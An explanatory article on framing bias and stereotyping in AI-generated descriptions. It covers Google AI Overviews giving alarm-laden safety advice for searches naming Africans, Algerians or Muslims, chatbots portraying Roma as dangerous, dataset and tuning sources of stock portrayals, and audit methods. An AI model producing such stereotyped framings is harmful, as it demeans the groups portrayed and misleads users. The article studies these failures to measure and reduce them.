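# Framing bias and stereotypes in AI-generated descriptions of people, places and events

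## What framing and stereotyping mean in generated text and images

Language models and image generators work from short requests that leave most details open, and they fill in the rest. A request for "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's sex, age or country, and a request for a summary of a war doesn't specify which events should come first. Framing bias is a consistent tilt in which facts appear, which come first, and which words describe them. Stereotyping is a related pattern in which a group appears with the traits that people already expect of it. Both can occur in a description that contains no false statements, so fact-checking can miss them.

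### The "I'm alone with a..." searches

In August 2026 a fault in Google Search brought the problem to wide public attention. Google's AI Overviews are language-model summaries that appear above the usual list of links. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) put the overviews' audience at more than two billion people, who may not realise that a machine wrote the answer. According to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, users can scroll past an overview but cannot turn it off.

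A Reddit user noticed that the search "I'm alone with a..." returned very different advice depending on which group of people completed the phrase. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone*, repeated the test for the news site Futurism. Searching with "an African" returned advice to lock the door, move to a safe place and call 911 if in danger, and "an Indian" returned much the same. Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, reports for Euronews that the suggestion for a Briton was a cup of tea.

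The French version came from a viral video by the comedian Alicia C'est Tout. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, an article for the technology outlet Next, quotes the two answers. The search about an Italian returned advice to enjoy the Italian charm and to listen to one's intuition if one felt unsafe. The search about an Algerian returned the police number and an emergency text line by the second sentence. Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, describes a similar result for religion. The search about a Muslim produced a harmful answer, while the same search about a Christian or a Hindu did not seem to. There were exceptions, such as "I am alone with a Haitian", which returned a reply that a person's origin makes no difference to the situation.

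Saliou extended the test to three chatbots: Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. To varying degrees, all three gave more favourable answers about the Western nationalities she tried than about several African ones, and all three presented Roma people as dangerous. Imperatrice (2026), in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*, ran a similar comparison for the French site Numerama. The differences in degree between the chatbots are hard to interpret because the prompts differed slightly. Hajdari notes that only Gemini responded to the bare statement, while ChatGPT and Claude had to be asked a direct question.

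Google replied publicly on X on 20 August, saying that "the results for this type of search are not what they should be". Hajdari gives the same date but says users started their tests on 23 August, which would put the reply before the complaint. Other reports support the 20 August date. Tangermann and Christian published that day, after the Reddit post, and Mitra came across an Instagram post about the Muslim query that evening. The French wave began on 23 August with the comedian's video. French users had only had the feature since 22 July, according to *AI Overviews just launched in France* (Deda, 2026).

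Some of the answers then changed. According to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026), a summary of Futurism's reporting, searches that named a nationality returned neutral answers after Futurism contacted Google, while a search about someone from the US city of Virginia Beach still returned the warning. By 26 August, HuffPost found that the same prompts produced generic replies or requests for more context. The fix does not seem to have reached every language. Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026), a Russian tabloid report from 2 October, describes searches in Russian that returned ideas for a pleasant time with a Belarusian, but advice to find a crowded place or seek help with an Avar, a member of a people from the Caucasus.

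These users improvised a standard research tool, the counterfactual prompt pair, which is two prompts that are identical except for the group, place or language they name. Since everything else stays fixed, a systematic difference between the answers must come from the word that changed. Such pairs can also test explanations. Google told Futurism that the word "alone" had tripped a safety flag, but the search about the Briton also contained "alone". The flag may explain why a warning appeared at all, and perhaps why Virginia Beach got one, but it cannot by itself explain why the answers for some nationalities mentioned tea.

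Comparing answers to two prompts that differ only in the group they name can reveal bias only if the group should make no difference to the answer. "What do people eat at weddings in Italy?" and the same question about Algeria should get different answers, so a difference between them is not in itself evidence of bias.

### Accurate sentences, slanted descriptions

Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, gave the most widely used definition of framing in a 1993 article. He defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text, in a way that promotes a particular definition of a problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Framing therefore depends as much on what a text omits as on what it includes.

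The advice about being alone with an African fits this definition closely, though almost nothing in it is incorrect. People in danger should call the emergency services, and the overview even noted that being alone with someone is a concern only if one feels threatened. But the user had mentioned no danger. By opening with advice about locked doors and 911, the text defined an ordinary situation as a threat and supplied the remedy, without making any claim about Africans. The framing in the French pair is subtler. Both answers mentioned safety, but the Italian one mentioned charm first, so much of the difference lay in order and emphasis.

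A description can also mislead through omission alone. Nairobi has one of Africa's largest informal settlements, and it also has a national park on its edge and a busy technology sector. A paragraph built only from facts like the first would be accurate but still leave a reader with a poor idea of the city.

A stereotype is a generalised belief about a group, applied to its members regardless of how they differ. Stereotypes can be flattering, such as that of the charming Italian. Researchers call the harm done by how a group is portrayed representational harm. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) contrasts it with allocational harm, the unequal distribution of resources or opportunities. An Algerian suffers representational harm when he finds a police statistic attached to his nationality, and allocational harm when a screening program rejects his rental application because he is Algerian.

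A default portrayal is what a system produces when the prompt doesn't specify a trait. If the prompt "a nurse" nearly always produces a picture of a woman, then a woman is the default. A marked group is one that people describe by its difference from an assumed norm, while leaving the norm unmentioned. For example, English speakers say "a female surgeon" far more readily than "a male surgeon". The two concepts are connected in generated images because a user who wants anyone other than the default has to say so in the prompt.

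### How a model arrives at one description

To build a language model, developers first collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, split it into short pieces called tokens, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. The model then assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. If most articles that mention a certain country are about war, words about war become likely after the country's name. Ngo (2025) writes that models trained on internet text inherit its biases and perpetuate its stereotypes, with a risk of both representational and allocational harm.

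Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. In the common method, diffusion, developers add random noise to the training pictures and train the model to remove it, using the caption as a guide. The model receives the caption as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or image so that similar items have similar numbers. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt.

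Post-training then shapes a model's answers using examples and preferences. People or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind preferred. Much of a chatbot's politeness and caution comes from this stage, and its readiness to offer emergency numbers may too. Post-training can also contribute to mode collapse, in which outputs concentrate on a few typical answers when many others would be valid. For example, a model may keep giving fictional scientists the same handful of names when it could use thousands.

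The product built around a model also affects what users see. Developers add standing instructions that are hidden from the user, and they run safety filters. A search product also gives the model web pages to summarise, and many image tools use prompt rewriting, which expands or alters the request before the image model receives it. Google attributed problems to this layer twice in 2026. In July, users compared overviews for "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and the same question about a black doctor, and Google blamed the websites behind the answer, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). In August, Google blamed the safety flag. If either explanation is even partly right, a result from Google Search may not hold for the Gemini chatbot, although the two products share a family of models.

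A text generator usually picks each token at random, choosing more often the tokens that training made more likely. An image generator starts from random noise, and different noise gives a different picture. The same prompt can therefore produce a woman one time and a man the next, even when the system hasn't changed.

### Why one output proves little

Suppose a search engine attaches a safety warning to 30% of "alone with" searches, regardless of the nationality named. If a user tries one search about an African and one about a Briton, there is a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) that only the first brings a warning. About one tester in five would therefore have screenshots that suggest bias in an unbiased system, and those testers are the most likely to post their results. A single pair of searches can also miss real bias. If the true rates were 30% for one group and 10% for the other, neither search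 would bring a warning 63% of the time, and the user would conclude that nothing was wrong.

With a hundred searches per group, an unbiased system of this kind would rarely show a gap above 13 percentage points, so a true difference of 20 points would usually be detectable.

Viral tests have other problems besides chance. Mitra points out that search results almost certainly differ by place, time and user, which would explain why people reported conflicting answers. Some screenshots are also fake. Google's 2024 blog post *AI Overviews* said this was true of "a very large number" of those then in circulation. There is still good evidence for the August case, because separate testers, in at least two languages, found differences in the same direction, and Google conceded the point. But viral tests cannot show how often the warnings appeared or which groups got the most of them, because people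 choose which groups to try and share the results that shock them.

Answering those questions requires an audit, a study that sends a system many planned prompts and analyses all the outputs for patterns. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) connects the Google affair to one such audit, StereoTales, in which the AI security company Giskard tested 23 models in ten languages and found harmful associations in every model. Audits like this produce too much text to read by hand, so auditors often use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores the outputs of other models. The judge can also be biased, so careful auditors compare a sample of its labels with human ones.

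A common measure calculated from labeled outputs is lift, which is how many times more often a trait appears with a given group than in the outputs overall. If 2% of all generated stories involve poverty, and 10% of the stories about people from one country involve it, the lift for that country is 5.

Deciding what the numbers should be is harder. Auditors need a reference distribution to compare the outputs with, such as labour statistics, equal shares or human-written text. A generator that draws women in 30% of its pictures of surgeons shows too few if the reference is equal shares, but the right number if the reference is a country where 30% of surgeons are women. The choice of reference depends on whether pictures should mirror the world as it is, which data can't settle. Counterfactual pairs avoid some of this difficulty because the outputs for each prompt are compared with those for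 the other.

### The other meaning of "framing"

Psychologists use "framing" in a different sense. The framing effect, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1981, is people's tendency to respond differently to the same information when its wording changes. Applied to AI, this concerns whether the wording of a prompt changes the model's response, whereas framing in Entman's sense is a property of the generated text.

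The DeFrame study is about prompts. Its example is a stereotype in two wordings, "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". Lim and colleagues measure a model's bias on a set of positively worded prompts, P⁺, and again on negatively worded ones, P⁻, and call the difference framing disparity:

FD = Bias(P⁺) − Bias(P⁻)

One test uses BBQ, a set of questions about short scenarios, and includes only scenarios that give too little information to decide between two people, so the right answer is "Unknown". A positive bias score means that the model's answers lean towards the stereotype, and a negative score means that they lean against it. On questions about disability, a small version of Meta's Llama model scored −13.3 with the positive or neutral wording and 28.1 with the negative wording, a difference of 41.4 points. Across the benchmark, bias was about twice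 as large on average under negative wording. On a second set of prompts, which called for free-form answers, all eight of the main models tested instead gave harmful responses more often to the positive versions.

These were fairly small open models, and the exact figures may not carry over to the largest systems. But auditors face the same problem with any model. A study that uses only one wording may show only the model's best or worst behavior. If the wording changes along with the group, auditors cannot determine which change affected the answer.

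## How training turns patterns on the web into stock portrayals

If seven out of ten stories about nurses on the web were about women, a model that had learned the web's proportions exactly would write about a male nurse in three stories out of ten. Chatbots can do so far less often. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, and by default the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. Even when the opening mentioned the nurse "and his partner", some continuations made the nurse a woman.

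According to Rios-Sialer, stock portrayals arise because the training data contain some kinds of people and situations far more often than others, and the trained model then produces the most common patterns even more often than they appear in the data. When the training data are public, researchers can check how much of the problem comes from the data by counting these patterns. How much a model then amplifies them is harder to determine, because it varies between models and most developers don't publish their post-training data.

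### What 400 million captions contain

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million web images with captions. Developers have trained many image models on it or its larger successor, LAION-5B. The collection had no labels for the gender or race of the people pictured, so claims about its biases rested on small samples or captions alone. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) added these labels in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*.

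An object detector first found 276.8 million people in the images that were still online. The team dropped everyone whose outline box measured less than 30 pixels on a side, which left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. Because that was far too many to label by hand, three vision-language models labelled a sample of several million boxes, and the team kept almost only those on which all three agreed. It trained a smaller classifier on these, then used it to label the whole collection for perceived gender and for seven categories of perceived race or ethnicity. The classifier could also label a box "unclear", and it did so for race in more than half of the boxes.

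Two people checked 648 of the images. Neither they nor the classifier confused men with women, although the classifier sometimes guessed gender from clothing where the people answered "unclear". The two people agreed much less about race. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.654, and they disagreed especially often over who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern. The classifier's average kappa with them was 0.638, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

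Girrbach and colleagues used these labels to measure how often each group appears with words related to crime. They collected every image whose caption contained at least one of 63 such words, then compared each group's share of those images with its share of the whole collection. The share of people labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher than expected. For people labelled Black it was 51% higher, and for men 57% higher. The shares of people labelled Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian were 13% to 20% higher, while those of people labelled White and East Asian were both 22% lower.

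The tone of the captions also differed by race and gender. Excluding neutral captions, 40% of those with Middle Eastern people were negative, the highest share for any racial group. The share was 33% for men and 21% for women.

When a caption contains a crime word, the person in the picture could be a lawyer, a victim or an actor in a police drama rather than a criminal. This matters little for training, since an image model learns to connect whatever is in the picture with whatever is in the caption. A more serious problem is that the classifier may have learned to use settings as well as faces, because the team found its training examples for race by searching captions for related countries and terms. If the classifier is more likely to label a man Middle Eastern when he stands in a war zone, the link with violence will look stronger than it is.

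The team also sorted machine-written descriptions of the 200 million people by topic. Firearms and the military were among the topics most typical of Middle Eastern men, and poverty and hunger were among those most typical of Black women. For White people, the topics included ageing, pregnancy and flowers. These subjects concern everybody, which suggests that web pages tend to illustrate general topics with White people and show other groups when the topic is their region or their troubles. This pattern makes one group the default in a dataset, even though nobody has described it that way.

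### From captions to models

The labels also let Girrbach and colleagues test whether models reproduce the imbalances in their training data. The main comparison covered 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the images whose captions contained it, kept those that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women.

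They then measured the same words in two kinds of model. CLIP gives images and texts embeddings in a shared space, so they could check whether the embedding of "sailor" was closer to the embeddings of pictures of men or women. For Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, they aimed for 100 usable pictures per word and counted the women. They then fitted a straight line to predict a model's gender bias on each word from the share of women in the data.

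A linear fit accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in gender bias in CLIP, depending on which pictures of men and women were used for the comparison, and for 63% and 64% in two versions of Stable Diffusion. The claim that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of these models' gender bias comes from these results.

The 60–70% figure describes differences between words. It doesn't measure how much of the stereotype about nurses, for example, comes from the data, or show that the model keeps the data's proportions. Women might make up 40%, 45%, 55% and 60% of the training pictures for four occupations, and 30%, 40%, 60% and 70% of the generated ones. A straight line fits these numbers perfectly, even though the generator has doubled each occupation's distance from an even split.

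A good fit doesn't prove cause either. To show that the captions produced the bias, the study would have had to change them, retrain the model and check whether the bias changed too, which it did not do. The Stable Diffusion models were also trained on parts of LAION-5B, which the team only expected to resemble the collection it had labelled. They processed prompts with a text encoder that OpenAI had trained on unpublished data. Still, the simplest explanation for such a strong relationship over thousands of words is that the models learned much of their gender bias from how often each gender appears with each word.

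Some of the unexplained remainder may come from indirect links, because a word that seldom appears with people can pick up a gender association from another word it often accompanies. Curved fits improved the prediction by only one to three percentage points.

The test was inconclusive for race because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't White. The crime figures therefore apply only to the dataset. Finding out whether a generator draws more Middle Eastern men when asked for a criminal requires auditing its outputs.

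### Tracing associations in text

Language models learn the same kind of associations early in training. The developers of a few open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints on pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italy full of lazy people and one that calls it full of diligent people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall lean toward stereotypes.

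In the Allen Institute for AI's smallest OLMo 2 model, the score rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, the initial learning from web data, and then levelled off. Yahia and colleagues also counted how often the key words of each sentence appeared together in the training text. These counts were unrelated to the model's leanings at the very start, but a relationship appeared within the first 2,000 training steps, while the model was learning to predict ordinary text, and it persisted. This would be expected if the model learns to link "Italy" with "lazy" in the same way it learns to link "bread" with "butter", from words appearing together in the text.

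The same study comes closer to testing cause than the LAION work does, because it compared 25 models whose developers had varied only the training text. The choice of text made little difference overall. On the StereoSet benchmark, models trained on different mixtures of two web collections scored between 61.0% and 63.5%. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both of the study's benchmarks, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. These stereotypes seem to be spread widely through web text, so removing one bad source doesn't remove them.

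In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) looked for the documents that taught a model to link a particular dish with a particular country, which counts over a whole corpus can't identify. They gave an earlier model, OLMo-7B, openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" and collected 300 completions for each of 110 cultures, with a similar set for clothing. Then they searched the model's training data for every food and garment it had named.

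Li and colleagues counted a document as evidence of a link between an item and a culture if the two appeared near each other and the text was mainly about that culture. They classed an item as memorised for a culture if an unusually large share of the item's documents linked it to that culture. Miso soup was classed as memorised for Japan, and biryani for India.

The model had memorised 46% of the 2,370 different foods and 26% of the 1,002 garments for at least one culture, but these items made up only 4% of the food answers and less than 1% of the clothing answers. Generic items such as chicken, rice and jeans, which the model gave for at least half of all cultures, made up 79% of the food answers and 91% of the clothing answers. In the clothing data, nearly all the generic items were at least a thousand times more frequent than the memorised ones.

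The results behind these averages varied widely between cultures. About 42% of the food answers for Mexico were memorised items, compared with none for Trinidad. Cultures that appear often in the training data had more memorised items, and the model also attributed those items to neighbouring cultures, for example by describing a Korean person as wearing a kimono. A thinly documented culture therefore gets either generic items or another culture's emblems. The prompt partly invites this, since "probably" calls for a guess based on nationality alone.

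Researchers have also traced longer answers to training data. *OLMoTrace* is a tool that finds training passages that match a model's output. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied it to a larger OLMo model's English answers to moral questions and found that 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining and 2.8% from post-training. Post-training data make up far less than 2.8% of all the text the model has seen, so they supplied more matches relative to their size than pretraining data did.

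### Three thousand lighthouse stories

A small part of the training data can have a large effect on the stories models write. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five near-identical requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each to each of four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51% of them, the word "keeper" in 48%, and a character called Elias in more than a quarter.

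The name "Elias" occurs about 2,400 times per million words in the generated stories but 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 recent English-language novels, so published fiction is not the source of its frequency. The name is similarly rare in amateur fiction on Reddit and in the web text used in pretraining.

That left post-training, where Hamilton and Mimno could examine the complete data for one model, OLMo 3. Of the 78,958 stories they found there, only 3,053, or under 4%, contained any of the 11 words. The proportion rose with each stage, from 3.0% in the example answers that the model learns to imitate, to 8.0% in the preferred answers in preference pairs, to 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

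The tracing narrows down the possible sources of the pattern but doesn't establish its cause. Hamilton and Mimno did not train a model without the 3,053 stories, so the lighthouses might have appeared anyway. Some of the 11 words, such as "baker" and "mayor", are also common enough to appear in any kind of story. Several of the source datasets appear to contain text by other language models, which may already have overused the name Elias. In that case, the stories are partly a result of the pattern. Hamilton and Mimno stress that frequency alone can't explain the pattern. They leave the question to later work, but guess that tuning steers models away from the adult content and copyrighted characters that fill many of the other stories, so that the gentle lighthouse keeper remains.

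If that guess is right, a process that selects the safest available answer would also favour the most conventional portrayal of a real person or place, even if the data contained many others.

### Why tuning favours the familiar

The people who rate the answers are another reason to expect models to favor conventional ones. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and to judge it more accurate. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the term "typicality bias" for raters' resulting tendency to choose the more predictable of two equally good answers.

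In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict the raters' preferences. They then tune the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, known as the reference model. Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward for a response y to a prompt x is its true quality plus a bonus for being typical:

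r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives to the response, α is the strength of the raters' typicality bias, and ε(x) is noise. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting, the best possible tuned model is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Here ∝ means that the values are divided by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The last factor is the same for all responses of equal quality, so it cancels out when comparing them. This leaves the reference model's probabilities raised to the power γ, which is above 1 whenever raters have any typicality bias.

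If a model initially completes "The nurse picked up" with "her" 70% of the time and "his" 30% of the time, and γ is 2, squaring these probabilities gives 0.49 and 0.09. Dividing each by their sum, 0.58, turns the 70/30 split into about 84/16. With γ at 5, the split becomes about 99/1. This can happen even if no rater holds any view about nurses.

A developer can cancel this bias, or overcorrect it, by deliberately rewarding less typical answers. For example, to restore the 70/30 split when γ is 2, the reward for "his" would have to exceed the reward for "her" by about 0.85β.

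The arithmetic is less simple for longer answers, because the exponent applies to each complete response, not to groups of responses. If the 70% consists of seven different stories about women, each with a probability of 10%, and the 30% is a single stock story about a man, squaring gives 0.07 for the women together and 0.09 for the man. The probability of a story about a man therefore rises from 30% to 56%. Typicality bias favours the single most conventional answer, which isn't always about the larger group.

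To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public set of rated answers. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same correctness score, and found that the more predictable answer tended to receive the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 with one reference model and 0.65 with another, each plus or minus 0.07.

These figures make a real preference for predictable text very likely, but some of what looks like bias is probably good judgement. Equally correct answers can differ in quality, and clear, well-organised writing is probably more predictable than muddled writing. The estimates also use the average probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole response, so one can't calculate γ for a real model by inserting 0.57 into the formula.

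The formula also does not explain the lighthouse stories on its own. Raising probabilities to a power makes common things more common, but the name Elara, which appears in 13% of the generated stories, is almost absent from novels and very rare on the web. The formula could make Elara common only if the reference model already gave the name a relatively high probability. That is possible, because developers often apply preference tuning to a model already trained on example answers, and OLMo 3's examples included some of the 3,053 stories.

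Tuning can also enlarge small preferences other than the one for typicality. Suppose that two framings of a dispute are equally likely at first, and 55% of raters prefer one of them. A reward model that learns this exactly gives the favoured framing a reward about 0.2 higher. If β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of that framing by about 7.4, so the tuned model uses it 88% of the time.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately caused this kind of narrowing to study it. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and trained copies of three models to favour one side or the other. With the simplest training method, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions well before they had gone through the training set once. They also leaned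 the same way on topics outside the training set and when answering in their own words.

Further training also made the models worse at presenting the other side, even when the prompt told them to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested perspective. Briefly training the models on that identification task restored much of the lost ability, but their default perspective stayed mostly the same. Dierking and colleagues designed the original training to be one-sided, so the results show what tuning can do. Commercial models may be affected less because developers tune them towards many goals at once.

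### How much range current models have lost

There is plenty of evidence that tuned models repeat themselves. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when every option should have been equally likely. On some prompts, one option was more than a million times as likely as another. Users can usually make a model's choices more random by raising a setting called temperature, but no available setting comes close to evening out a difference that large. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that when Gemma 3, an open Google model, named cities, four of them made up 75% of its answers.

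Such tests compare a model with an ideal of even choice, and they don't by themselves show that post-training is responsible. Showing that requires comparing stages of the same model. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, cite work on NoveltyBench, a test of how many different answers a model can give, in which diversity fell with each successive stage of tuning. They connect this loss to clichés about social groups, which portray members as more alike than they are. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, review similar evidence, including a study by Liu in which training on example answers preserved diversity and preference tuning reduced it. After tuning, all the answers to a question meant the same thing for between 40% and 79% of the questions in one benchmark.

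Mozo Quesada and colleagues also show that the repetition doesn't depend on particular words. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. When the prompt banned the overused names, the models overused other names instead, and more than half of the realistic names disappeared as well. By analogy, a developer who blocks one stock image of a country may get another in its place, though the researchers didn't test this.

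Zhang and colleagues argue that much of the variety missing from a tuned model's answers is still in the model. When asked to name a US state, a tuned model kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. But when they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a list of states with probabilities, the probabilities averaged over ten attempts came close to the states' frequencies in a large web corpus. Requests of this kind, which they call verbalized sampling, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did.

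The probabilities may be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the technique did about as well as a plain request for many answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid ones when it only listed them and 87% when it also stated probabilities. A small Llama model did about one percentage point better with probabilities. Either way, a model that can list dozens of valid answers has not lost them, even if it gives the same one every time a user asks for just one.

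Yahia and colleagues found that post-training changed stereotypes very little in the checkpoints they studied, with bias scores staying roughly level through every stage of tuning. This contradicts the account given here less than it seems to, because the score counts only which of two sentences is more probable. Raising both probabilities to the same power never changes their order, so a model could go from 70/30 to 99/1 on every pair and keep the same score.

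A second measurement in the study, the size of the gap between the two sentences on a logarithmic scale, is harder to reconcile with strong narrowing. If the formula held for these sentences and their true quality were equal, the gap would grow by a factor of γ, doubling when γ is 2. Instead, the gap for stereotypes about professions grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, and shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2. For stereotypes about race, it shrank slightly in all three models.

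The most likely explanation is that post-training mainly affects how a model answers requests, while the test sentences are plain text, not responses to requests. Raters may also have marked down openly prejudiced answers, which would offset the typicality bonus. The models compared were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones could differ. But for now, the study is good evidence that post-training mostly leaves in place the associations a model learned from the web and doesn't reliably strengthen them.

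### Models that vary too much

The evidence doesn't support the general claim, made by some writers, that low diversity is built into language models. Research on preference tuning is mixed. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that it reduced diversity in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report that some families of models lose most of their diversity while learning from example answers, and others lose it during preference tuning.

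*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) presents the most direct challenge. It measures diversity by collision, the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For a fixed set of options, this is the sum of the squares of their probabilities. A 70/30 split has a collision probability of 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and the sharpened 84/16 split has one of about 0.74.

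The collision ratio R is the chance that two randomly chosen answers from the model match, divided by the same chance for the people it is supposed to represent. A ratio of 1 means the model varies as much as they do. A higher ratio indicates mode collapse, and a lower ratio means the model varies too much. If people split 70/30 between two answers and the model splits 84/16, R is about 1.3.

Skobelev and colleagues tested two Gemma models and two Qwen3.5 models, all small and tuned to follow instructions. In one task, the models answered questions from three large social surveys as a member of a given demographic group. Three of the models had collapsed on all three surveys, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth had a ratio close to 1. The collapse was worst on the World Values Survey, the only one of the three that covers many countries.

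The other task was to write computer programs. Because exact matches are too rare, the team measured how similar two programs were. Both Gemma models again varied too little compared with human programmers, but both Qwen models varied too much. The larger Qwen model's answers had been too uniform on the surveys, so the same model can vary too little on one task and too much on another.

This doesn't refute typicality bias, because Zhang and colleagues predict that a tuned model will be less varied than the model it started from, while Skobelev and colleagues ask whether it is less varied than people. A model that began with far more variety than human programmers could lose some in tuning and still have more than they do.

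As a remedy, they trained the models further on real human answers (fine-tuning). With more than roughly 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for all four models on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on human programs also moved every model closer to the human level, whether it had started above or below it.

The team proved that the difference between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. Training on human answers reduces that divergence, so with enough data the model's diversity has to approach the human level.

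The amount of fine-tuning data matters. The smaller Qwen model started with about the right diversity on the surveys, and a small amount of fine-tuning made it worse. On the General Social Survey, its ratio rose to 2.2 before further data brought it back down. A developer with only a few hundred examples could therefore worsen the problem they were trying to fix.

A model can also match human diversity without matching human answers. If 70% of people say yes and a model says yes 30% of the time, the collision probabilities are identical and R is 1. This is a serious limitation for measuring stereotypes, because a model could draw a varied set of people and still assign them the wrong jobs. Developers can correct a model's survey answers by training it on more of the respondents' real answers, but pictures of surgeons have no respondents, so the developer has to choose a reference distribution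 before collecting any examples.

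## Who appears when the request names no group

Auditors measure a default portrayal by repeatedly sending a prompt that leaves gender and race open, such as "a photo of a surgeon". They label the gender and race of the person in each output and compare each group's share with a reference distribution.

### Two ways to compute the gap

Suppose that 30% of the workers in an occupation are women, and that an image generator shows women in 10% of its pictures of that occupation. The generator under-represents women by 20 percentage points compared with labour statistics, and by 40 points compared with an equal split of 50%.

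If the developer then adjusts the generator until half of the pictures show women, the gap against equal shares is zero, but the gap against labour statistics is +20 points, as large as before but in the opposite direction. A set of pictures can match both equal shares and labour statistics only if the occupation itself is evenly split.

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, make both comparisons for pictures of 20 occupations:

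amplification gap = % women in the pictures − % women in the workforce

stereotype score = |% men in the pictures − 50|

The first generator in the example has a stereotype score of |90 − 50| = 40. The name is a little misleading because taking the absolute value removes the sign. A generator that drew nine male nurses for every female one would also score 40, even though its images would contradict the stereotype.

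With 100 pictures per occupation, chance alone can move a share near 50% by about 10 points either way.

Race involves more than two categories, so there are several gaps to report at once. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, combine them into one number, the total variation distance:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

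Here P(x) is the share of group x in the pictures and Q(x) is its share in the reference. In the example, the share of women is 20 points below the reference and the share of men is 20 points above it, so the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. To match the reference, a fifth of the pictures would have to show a woman instead of a man.

### Invented workers in 41 occupations

Language models also invent people, for example when a design team asks for profiles of imaginary customers. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. Each request named only the occupation and the country, and was made in a fresh conversation so that a model couldn't balance one profile against another. The team collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model, except DeepSeek,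 which supplied 1,000. They report a total of over 1.5 million, but these numbers multiply to about 1.27 million. Every profile stated a gender and an ethnicity, so nobody had to guess them from a face. The team compared the profiles with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave all workers the same gender, GPT-4 did so for 99% of workers, and Gemini for 89%. Choosing the more common gender is defensible for a single profile because it is the better guess, but doing so across thousands of profiles leaves out nearly all workers of a different gender.

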